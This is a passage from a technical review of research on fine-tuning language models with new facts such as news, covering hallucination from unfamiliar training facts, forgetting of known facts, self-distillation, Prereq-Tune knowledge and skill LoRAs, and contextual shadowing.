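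The answers with no known claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims instead of 16.5, which could affect the comparison. The experiment cannot show how training on unknown facts causes harm, because those facts may also interfere with facts the model already stores, as Kaplan and colleagues argue.

On OLMo 3 7B, Becker and colleagues tested only human answers and Recall Rewrite. The supported share of claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and refusals rose from 3 to 120. Because they didn't test outside evidence on OLMo, only the Qwen results compare it with the model's own recall.

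OLMo's developers have also released versions from each stage of its full training. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, refusals rose from 9 to 229 and the share of claims that were supported rose from 30.7% to 51.8%. The number of supported claims also rose slightly, so more refusals need not mean fewer correct statements overall. The rise in refusals fits Schulman's and Goldberg's view that feedback on its own answers teaches a model when to decline, although much of the change had already come with an intermediate round of preference training.

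Recall Rewrite also made Qwen refuse too often. On questions about invented concepts, it declined 66.3% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 43.9% after training on human answers, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

### What this leaves for news

Recall Rewrite would remove the new facts a developer wants to teach. For example, a training answer might include the claim that inspectors found a crack in the main bearing of the Velmouth bridge. The original model would answer five questions about this claim twice each, and hardly any of the ten answers would mention a crack. Recall Rewrite would therefore treat the claim as unknown and either omit it from the answer or replace the answer with a refusal. The trained model would be less likely to invent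 a cause for the bridge's closure, but it still wouldn't have learned the real one.

The other methods also reduce guessing without teaching the model anything new. Kang and colleagues' relabelling would replace the answer with "I don't know". Evidence Rewrite would keep the crack only if the model happened to guess it, and reinforcement learning can reward the correct answer only after the model has produced it.

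A developer could try to get both by training on the news answers and adding "I don't know" for details the article omits, such as who designed the bridge. But at the start of training, the crack and the designer are equally unfamiliar to the model. It can't distinguish the question it should answer from the one it should refuse until it has memorised the fact about the crack, so at first the refusals resemble Kang and colleagues' random ones. They might work better late in training, once the model has learned the article's facts, but none of these experiments tested that.

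Becker and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is a poor way to add knowledge and recommend retrieval or further training on plain text. That is somewhat too pessimistic, because Zhao and colleagues did teach Gemini models new facts by fine-tuning, though with a great deal of training data per fact. A less drastic remedy than leaving the facts out, which follows from the behaviour-cloning argument, is to give the student the missing knowledge before or while it learns to answer. Liu and colleagues do this by first storing the facts in a separate set of weights. Gao suggests putting everything the demonstrator knows into the model's context, but considers this impractical because people leave so much unsaid. It is much easier in news training, because the article contains most of what the teacher knows and the student doesn't.

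## How learning new facts damages old ones

Besides encouraging guesses, training on unfamiliar facts can damage a model's recall of facts it learned earlier. Teaching a model why the Velmouth bridge closed changes weights that also store older facts, such as the capital of Australia. Researchers have measured this forgetting mostly with short questions about people, places and creative works.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

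Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) set up the experiment that later studies built on in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions generated from a public database of facts. Before training, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely token, plus 16 randomly sampled answers.

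| Category | Likeliest answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

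A model might store a fact and still fail all these attempts, but the label seems to be right for most of the test questions labelled Unknown. Even after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of them correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the set, and its test accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the set contained.

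They summarised the pattern with a linear formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

The two $N$s count the known and unknown training examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but many of the measurements come from neighbouring passes of the same training run, so the fit is less impressive than it sounds.

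The four-point figure also understates the damage to well-known facts, because the test included many questions the model could never answer. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes when every training fact was unknown, but stayed above 98% when every training fact was HighlyKnown.

The damage also affected kinds of facts that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to produce answers without drawing on its knowledge, which is the behaviour-cloning explanation.

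The researchers also tried replacing the training answers the model didn't already know with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer then stayed at 61.8% through 50 passes, while with the original answers it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. But the model trained with "I don't know" answered fewer than 60% of the questions. Over the whole test, it was right about 36% of the time at the early stopping point and 34% after 50 passes, less often than the model trained on the original answers.

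### Eight thousand known facts and eight thousand new ones

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen 2.5-1.5B, and looked for a way to teach them new facts without making them forget old ones. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 unknown ones of four kinds: which country a place is in, capitals, the languages of creative works, and those works' countries of origin. They measured forgetting on other HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds.

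In the first pass or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the held-out old facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. A model trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the drop.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had learned less firmly. On MaybeKnown facts, it fell from about 64% to 43%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11–12 points on HighlyKnown facts and 18–19 on MaybeKnown ones. A developer who checks only famous facts after training a model on news could therefore miss much of the damage.

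Kaplan and colleagues had shown that updating only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. In intermediate cases, the model also kept more old facts when it learned fewer new ones. Updating one part of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge, let the model learn 24.2% of the new facts and left its accuracy on old facts at 88.3%. Updating another part let it learn 8.6% and left accuracy on old facts at 91.8%. The two larger models forgot old facts even when only the attention weights were updated, unless training was restricted to a single component of the attention layers.

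### Self-distillation

To break this link, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They first trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained the student on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student}).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The other term penalises the student at each token when its probabilities move away from the teacher's, and $\lambda$, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty.

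Unlike the teacher in context distillation, this one has not been given the new facts. The student learns the news only through $L_{\text{task}}$, and the teacher is there to keep the rest of the student's behaviour from changing. For a question about why Velmouth closed its bridge, the teacher might favour "ship" and give "crack" a probability of 1%. $L_{\text{task}}$ then pushes the student towards "crack" while the penalty pulls it back towards "ship".

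A small calculation shows how the student can still learn the answer. Take a single answer token, and ignore a temperature setting that Kaplan and colleagues use to sharpen both distributions. If the teacher gives the correct token probability $q$, the total loss is lowest when the student gives it

$$p = \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

When $q$ is 1%, $p$ is 50.5%. "Crack" becomes the most likely token, while each alternative keeps half of the probability the teacher gave it, so their order doesn't change. The actual temperature setting changes $p$, but $p$ is still at least 50%.

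This has a possible drawback for news. If software samples tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, the student in this idealised case would still give one of the teacher's old guesses almost half the time. Accuracy figures based on the most likely answer would not show this.

The table compares self-distillation with two alternatives at their best settings. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that seem important for known facts.

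| Training | Accuracy on old facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its peak. On the two larger models, it reached about 95%, within 2–3 points of the accuracy from training on known facts alone. Self-distillation also helped when training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4, though that test had only 229 questions.

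Every method in the table also included training on 8,000 facts the model already knew. A developer who has only news articles would have to assemble such a set, and its contents would differ from model to model.

### Testing three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes of the forgetting. If the cause is behaviour cloning, any unknown facts should do similar harm, because they all teach the model to guess. If it is limited capacity, new facts displace old ones as the model runs out of room, so the harm should grow with the number of new facts. If it is interference, learning a new fact should disturb stored facts about similar things and leave the rest alone.

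They tested these predictions with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model was always asked which country a place was in, and it learned all the new facts in both conditions.

Training on a million facts about city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced those names, accuracy fell by 0–4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels hardly changed these results, so the damage depended on the name in the question rather than the answer.

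The model stored a million facts about random identifiers with little loss, so a simple lack of capacity can't explain the result. A general habit of answering can't explain it either, if that habit would damage known facts no matter what the new ones are about.

Two intermediate kinds of name gave a graded result. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers, then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. To measure how similar the new names were to real cities, they took the cosine between the model's internal representations of the two before training, where 1 means the same direction.

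| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Loss on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The representations of old places also moved during training. They shifted by about 11% with city-like names, but only about 5% with random identifiers or with city-like names under self-distillation. So self-distillation seems to prevent the same disturbance that random identifiers avoid. Applying the self-distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked almost as well as applying it to the full vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. For a question about a country, the most likely tokens are mostly other countries, which are the answers that could replace the right one.

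### Bergadena is in Greece, and so is Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each place $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the network, and each country $y$ has an answer vector $u_y$. A matrix $W$ stores the links between them, and the score of country $y$ for place $x$ is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x.$$

The model answers with the country that scores highest. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the memory by

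$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current guesses. Since Milan uses the same matrix, its scores change as well:

$$\delta_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

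The first part measures how strongly the step favours country $y$, and for Greece it is normally positive. The second measures how much the keys of the two places overlap. Suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 4 for Greece, and repeated training on Bergadena adds up to a push of 2 towards Greece. If the overlap is 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 1.4 to 5.4, and if Italy's score stays at 5, the model now puts Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.05, as it might be for a random identifier, the score for Greece rises only to 4.1 and the model still puts Milan in Italy.

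When the new facts involve many countries, the pushes partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues show that the remaining disturbance depends on the number of new facts $M$ multiplied by the average squared overlap. The chance of forgetting also depends on how far the right answer led before training, called the margin. MaybeKnown facts presumably had smaller margins, which is consistent with their being forgotten more often.

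The formula orders the four kinds of names correctly, but it gets another comparison wrong if we use the measured similarities as overlaps. For a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, $M$ times the squared overlap is at least 200,000. For ten thousand city-like names, it can't exceed 10,000, because no squared overlap is above 1. The identifiers, by the formula, should cause more forgetting, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names.

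The identifiers' true overlap would have to be below about 0.07 to fit the results. That is possible, because a model's representations can share a large common component that makes even unrelated names look similar. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts orderings, which it does for different names when the number of facts is fixed. But a developer can't use these similarities to predict how much forgetting a given news update will cause.

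### Confident answers about people the model never read about

Interference may also help explain some invented answers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, so the researchers knew exactly whom each model had read about. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer.

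The models first learned how common each value was, and only later which value belonged to which person. As soon as they began to learn about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong values for people outside the training set. A well-calibrated model asked where such a person studied, for example, would keep spreading its probability over all the universities in the data. The models were still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those they knew, so lower confidence gives some warning that an answer may be wrong.

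This happened without fine-tuning or a better-informed teacher, so learning facts about some people can be enough to make a model start inventing plausible details about others. Based on the memory formula, this may happen because the key for an unfamiliar name overlaps with the keys of stored names, so the model reads out a combination of their answers. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in the same memory would make unfamiliar names harder to distinguish, but they did not test this.

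Fine-tuning the models on new people caused performance on the original people to collapse within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Replaying old biographies reduced the final loss but not the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original training did not cause this harm, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%.

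The timing differs from Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy on old facts rose at first. Half of their training examples were known facts, which could have delayed the damage. Zucchet's main model also had just 44 million weights and had learned only biographies of this kind, so new and old facts overlapped about as much as they could.

The models' attention patterns stayed stable while the old facts disappeared. A toy network with no attention layers also reproduced the main results, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the forgetting to changes in the feed-forward layers.

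### Errors that spread to other questions

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that attention did change. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other half. In each of four further versions, the training questions about one attribute concerned people the model had never read about.

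| Attribute with new people in training | Accuracy with known people | Accuracy with new people |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other attributes fell only slightly, probably because the model was still training on known people for those. On real questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. In tests on real facts, and on models with up to 32 billion weights, accuracy again fell heavily on the same kind of question and much less on others.

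Some of the loss in the table may come from lack of practice rather than forgetting. When every training question about birth years concerns a new person, the model gets no practice at recalling the birth years it already knows. Dang and colleagues found that models did worse on an attribute when its training questions covered only new people than when they also covered known ones, even when there were few new people. Either damage to old facts or lack of practice could produce this result. Testing a model fine-tuned without any questions about birth years would help separate the two.

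Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to reduced attention to the person's name. After training on new facts, the model gave the name less weight when answering, and accuracy fell most where attention fell most. A penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the errors about the attribute with new people. But on the other attributes and the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further under the penalty, so the link between attention and errors is not simple. Attention stayed stable in Zucchet's study, which may be because the models and training were very different.

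The errors also spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on new people with one reasoning question, then tested it on variants of that question. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording alone can't be enough to cause the damage, because Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers appeared in the same question as the city-like names and did little harm. Kaplan and colleagues tested only one relation, so their experiment doesn't explain why learning about places damages facts about founders, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

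Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, is to train on the new facts first and put a small number of known facts at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% at the end worked much better than the same examples mixed in throughout. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the added facts did not cover, so the benefit does not come only from rehearsing particular answers. These scores measure old facts, so a developer adding news would also have to check that the final stage did not erase the new facts.

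### Old facts, new articles

News is mostly about familiar kinds of people and places, such as a football club with a new manager or a town with a broken bridge. If Kaplan and colleagues are right, these stories should overlap strongly with what a model has stored, so learning them should make it lose some old facts. A small update may do only modest damage, since learning 10,000 facts about city-like names caused a 10-point drop, and 50 articles contain far fewer facts. But Kaplan's invented places were new to the model, while a news story often changes one fact about someone the model has already learned about. The old and new facts then share a name, and could overlap more than any in the Bergadena experiment.

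*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to news because it trained models on short passages. It used 1,320 surprising texts, taught one at a time. One text linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on that text, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

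The leak occurred mainly when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, so it could be predicted. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. News often contains details that are this hard to predict. After learning about Velmouth, a model might wrongly attribute another bridge's closure to a cracked bearing, which would be both an invented detail and damage to what it had learned before. Sun and colleagues cut such leaks by 50–95%, while the models still learned the texts, by either expanding the text with intermediate "stepping stones" or discarding the largest weight changes.

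Kaplan and colleagues tested the model on places whose countries it could name correctly before the new training. They did not measure whether it invented details about the new facts. But the behaviour-cloning argument concerns questions the model can't answer. A model trained on a million random identifiers could still place Milan in Italy while naming a country for every town absent from its training data. Their results are evidence against behaviour cloning as an explanation of forgetting, but not as an explanation of guessing.

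Losing old facts and inventing details are easy to confuse. Becker and colleagues cite both Kaplan's study and Lin's as evidence that training on unfamiliar facts causes hallucinations, but Kaplan's counted lost facts, while Lin's counted unsupported statements in biographies. Becker's own comparison of training sets with different shares of known claims is better evidence about invention. Kaplan's measure does not cover the amputation in the answer about Officer Wilt, because Base had no facts about Wilt to lose.

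## Supplying the missing knowledge through a separate set of weights

In Prereq-Tune, Liu and colleagues teach the model the missing facts before training it on the full answers, whereas Becker and colleagues cut the answers down to what the model already knew. If the behaviour-cloning argument is right, learning the facts first should stop the model from learning to invent.

### One LoRA for facts, another for answering

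Software can load or remove a LoRA at any time, and Prereq-Tune uses two of them. The knowledge LoRA, $\Delta\theta_{\text{know}}$, trains on plain statements of fact, $D_{\text{know}}$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta_{\text{know}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}}).$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $L$ is the usual next-token loss. Liu and colleagues then freeze the knowledge LoRA and train a skill LoRA on top of it, using the requests and answers $D_{\text{task}}$:

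$$\min_{\Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}}).$$

By this point the model has stored John Estes's birth year. The skill LoRA can therefore lower the loss more by learning to use stored facts than by learning to guess a year.

After training, they remove the knowledge LoRA and keep the skill LoRA. They hope that a model trained to answer from the facts in the knowledge LoRA will also answer from the facts in its original weights. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, because the skill LoRA never trains without the knowledge LoRA. For short questions, they add a loss term that trains the skill LoRA alone on real questions. This narrows the gap between training and use, but it also brings back some ordinary fine-tuning on answers the model may not know.

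### Five versions of the same invented person

The skill LoRA could also lower its loss by memorising the training answers. To block this, Liu and colleagues train several knowledge LoRAs that hold different facts about the same invented people. One might contain only the birth year of a person called Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The request for a biography is the same each time, but the target answer includes only the facts in the loaded LoRA:

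$$\min_{\Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}}^{(k)} + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}}^{(k)}).$$

Suppose the $K$ biographies of a person all differ. A model that ignores which knowledge LoRA is loaded can at best give each of them probability $1/K$, so its average loss per biography is at least $\log K$, or about 1.6 for the five versions used here. To do better, the model has to use the loaded facts and leave out any that aren't loaded. For example, a biography based on the birth year alone must not name a birthplace.

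The people have to be invented because the original weights may already contain a real person's birthplace, and would still contain it after the knowledge LoRA is removed. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 397 people whose names have no Wikipedia entry, then split the biographies into single statements. Each version is a random selection of one person's statements, so the versions differ without contradicting one another. GPT-4 paraphrased every statement 15 times. It also turned each selection into a short passage and paraphrased that five times, and a separate knowledge LoRA was trained on the passages.

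### Fewer unsupported statements about real people

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. For biographies and medical answers, accuracy is the FActScore, excluding vague or subjective statements. The biographies cover the 183 people Min and colleagues used.

| Training | Biographies | Statements per biography | Medical answers | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.70% | 20.8 | 69.94% | 46.42% |
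| Ordinary fine-tuning, familiar examples only | 41.16% | 15.4 | 65.92% | 45.31% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Prereq-Tune's data | 15.44% | 20.6 | 64.44% | 44.98% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.30% | 16.0 | 74.35% | 47.91% |

For biographies and medical answers, Prereq-Tune trained the model only on invented subjects, yet the model wrote more accurately about real ones than after training on real Wikipedia text. Multiplying accuracy by length gives roughly 7 supported and 14 unsupported statements per biography after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 7 supported and 9 unsupported after Prereq-Tune. Prereq-Tune therefore cut unsupported statements by over a third without reducing supported ones. It also did best when Liu and colleagues varied the length of the training biographies, so shorter answers don't explain the result.

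Training only on familiar people gave about two thirds of the improvement on biographies, but it made medical answers worse. A developer who cares only about biographies might reasonably choose that simpler method.

The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of the missing facts, because both models trained on the same invented data. Biography accuracy was 30 points lower without the knowledge LoRA, but this probably overstates the effect. The model without the LoRA trained with settings chosen for Prereq-Tune. It also saw several different biographies for the same request with no way to tell which one to give, which would by itself encourage guessing.

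On short questions, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only about 32 correct answers out of 2,152. Ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage on these questions, even with 20,000 invented subjects in the training data.

Liu and colleagues also tried training a single LoRA on the facts and the short questions together. Accuracy fell to 40.66%, well below ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that learning so many new facts damaged old ones, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. If so, part of Prereq-Tune's advantage comes from removing the new facts before the test, which a developer teaching news can't do.

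For biographies, accuracy depended on the format of the facts. It was 38.75% with knowledge LoRAs trained on statements, 39.75% with those trained on passages, and 45.30% when skill training alternated between the two kinds. Liu and colleagues think LoRAs trained on different formats store facts differently, so alternating teaches the skill LoRA a more general way of using them. Alternating also doubled the number of knowledge LoRAs used in skill training, which may have helped. On short questions, the three scores were within one point of each other.

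A model trained with Prereq-Tune still invents some details. In a sample biography of the actress Eliza Dushku, the ordinary model's version listed her as Kelly Reynolds in *Dollhouse*, where she played Echo. The Prereq-Tune model's version correctly named her role in *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* but misnamed her character in *True Lies* as "Jessica Angel".

### What the model knows with and without the knowledge LoRA

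The published procedure discards the facts in the training data, which a developer working with news wants to keep. With only the skill LoRA loaded, the model answered 3.99% of short questions about the invented training subjects, compared with 3.93% for a model that had never seen them and 58.01% for one given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Liu and colleagues present the 3.99% figure as a success because it shows the skill LoRA did not pick up false facts. But if the training facts were about the Velmouth bridge, the finished model would not have learned about the crack.

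They did test what happens when a knowledge LoRA stays loaded. They trained two new knowledge LoRAs on conflicting facts about another set of invented people. For example, Mira Telka is an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. They had not trained the skill LoRA on these people or with these knowledge LoRAs.

| Loaded with the skill LoRA | Answers matching version 1 | Answers matching version 2 |
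|---|---|---|
| Knowledge LoRA, version 1 | 94.83% | 6.90% |
| Knowledge LoRA, version 2 | 13.22% | 95.40% |
| Nothing | 15.52% | 5.17% |

The answers almost always matched the loaded version. The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100, so some answers must have counted as correct under both versions, and the real rate of wrong-version answers is lower than 13%.

This is encouraging for news, because a developer might be able to train the skill once and then load new facts as they arrive. But the questions were short and asked for single facts, while a news story contains causes, sequences and quotations, which are harder to reduce to statements such as "Mira Telka is an architect". Liu and colleagues also don't compare this result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same people, so it isn't clear how much the separate skill LoRA contributed.

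### Methods that keep the new knowledge

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, keep the new facts and bring in the skill from elsewhere. They fine-tune a model on one set of documents and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers about them. Subtracting the weights before reinforcement learning from the weights after it leaves a "skill vector". They add this vector to a model fine-tuned on different documents:

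$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + (\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}).$$

On closed-book questions about a single newly taught passage, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.7% before training, 39.7% after fine-tuning on the passage and text generated from it, and 56.9% when the skill vector was also added. When the model learned 2,067 passages together, the vector added only 5.8 points. The main comparison doesn't include the original model with only the skill vector, so some of the gain may come from better recall of facts the model already knew.

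Accuracy also depended on when Tang and colleagues added the vector. On ten long documents, it was 32.9% without the vector, 36.5% when they added it before teaching the model the documents, and 44.6% when they added it afterwards. They think that later fine-tuning disrupts a skill already in the weights. If so, a developer who updates a model every day would do better to add the skill again after each update.

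Other researchers give each document its own LoRA and load the relevant ones when a question arrives. Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, train such modules to imitate a teacher that has the document. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, separate facts from skill much as Prereq-Tune does, but in the opposite order. They train and freeze a LoRA for the task, then train a knowledge LoRA for each document on top of it. If every document's LoRA also contained the answering skill, loading five of them would add that skill five times. To reduce the overlap, Su and colleagues add the penalty

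$$\lambda \left\lVert A_{\text{task}}\, A_{\text{know}}^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2,$$

where each matrix $A$ determines which directions in the model's internal representations a LoRA responds to. The penalty is zero when the two LoRAs respond to entirely separate directions. As the number of loaded documents rose from one to ten, performance generally held up better with this separation than without it. The results varied between models and datasets, however, and putting the documents in the prompt was sometimes just as good.

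*FCPRAG* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains each passage's LoRA on a mixture of examples with and without the passage in the prompt. A small network then sets how much each LoRA contributes. Results were mixed on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, where answers were scored by word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | No passages | Passages in prompt | Passage LoRAs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
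| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.56 | 17.15 | 17.28 | 38.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.58 | 19.73 | 21.30 | 20.77 |

With one LoRA per document, the system still has to find the right document, which is one of the problems that training on news might have avoided. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of 15 recent research papers its own LoRA and chose one for each question by text similarity. This could do worse than a single LoRA trained on all the papers, because the system sometimes loaded the wrong LoRA. Loading several LoRAs reduced that risk, but the facts in them interfered with one another. Scores fell with each LoRA added, even when all of them were relevant.

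A single LoRA avoids the search but can store only a limited amount. Back and colleagues found that larger LoRAs stored more in total, though smaller ones stored more per weight. The training format also made a large difference. On questions about the research papers, a grading model scored Llama-3.1-8B at 3.19 after training on the original text, 5.89 after training on question-answer pairs, and 6.82 after training on both plus summaries and rewritten versions. Like Liu and colleagues, they got their best result for a Llama model by presenting the same facts in more than one form.

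Even so, storing a document in a LoRA worked much less well than putting it in the prompt. On QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.01% without the text, 42.42% with a single LoRA trained on it, and 70.20% with the text in its prompt. Back and colleagues did not test a stream of daily news, but they name it as a next step.

These successors measure how well the model's answers match the correct ones, not how many details it invents. The evidence that supplying the missing knowledge reduces invention still comes mainly from Prereq-Tune, which removes the new knowledge before the test.

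An extension of Prereq-Tune could help a model that is meant to retain the news it learns. Liu and colleagues left some invented facts out of the knowledge LoRA and trained the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about them. For a story like Velmouth's, the knowledge LoRA would contain the crack but not the bridge's designer, so from the start of skill training the model could tell which question to answer and which to decline. The researchers tested this only on real questions, with the knowledge LoRA removed. The model correctly answered 54.94% of the questions within its knowledge and said "I don't know" to 85.63% of the others, compared with 53.20% and 85.32% for a model trained to decline real questions it couldn't answer. These gains are small, but the test doesn't cover the use that matters for news, where the knowledge LoRA stays loaded and the model has to distinguish what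 the article includes from what it leaves out.

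## Placing the article before the question

Liu and colleagues stored the missing facts in a separate LoRA before the model learned to answer. A developer can supply those facts with less work by putting the article before the question in the training example. The student then has the same article as the teacher and can copy the answer from it without guessing. This format can teach the model to use articles that a search system supplies later, although that skill can fade as training continues. But it seems to teach the model almost nothing about the Velmouth bridge itself, which matters if users ask about the bridge without supplying the article.

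### Seventy-five invented news items

The evidence on closed-book use comes from the New News dataset of Park, Zhang and Tanaka. It has 15 items in each of five fields: mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards and events. In one item, Japan Airlines starts supersonic flights that take 3.5 hours from Tokyo to Los Angeles. Another defines an operation, "logdiff", as log(|x − y| + 1). Each item comes with five four-option questions, 375 in all, which test whether a model can work out what follows from the news. Most questions include a wrong option that a model will probably choose if it hasn't read the item, so a model that hasn't been trained on the news may score below the 25% expected from random guessing.

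Park and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, one field at a time. In plain fine-tuning, a user asks to hear more about a topic and the assistant replies with the news item. They compared this with training on text the model had written itself with the item in its context. This text consisted of paraphrases, discussions of the item's implications, or question-answer pairs. The model wrote 1,024 short conversations per item and was trained on them for four passes.

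The models did much better with the item in the prompt than after plain fine-tuning. Of the three kinds of self-written text, question-answer pairs consistently worked best, and they helped most clearly in mathematics and coding. In the other fields, the trained models still tended to do worse than models given the item in the prompt.

These pairs leave out the item, so training on them is naïve distillation, which barely worked for Yu and Ji. As with Zhao and colleagues' Gemini models, the amount of data probably explains much of the difference, since a thousand conversations can cover every fact in a one- or two-sentence item many times.

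Plain fine-tuning does even worse by the end of training, when its accuracy almost always drops to zero. A model that simply had not learned the answers would normally get some four-option questions right by guessing. The fine-tuned model may always pick the tempting option, or it may have forgotten how to answer in the required format after thousands of examples in which it only reports news. Park and colleagues report the best of 11 checkpoints for each run, including the untrained model. This hides the collapse and gives a method that teaches nothing the same score as no training.

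They then repeated the training with the original news item placed before each conversation the model had written. This removed almost all of the learning, an effect called contextual shadowing. It occurred at every model size, whether the conversations contained paraphrases, implications or question-answer pairs.

### Why a visible answer teaches so little

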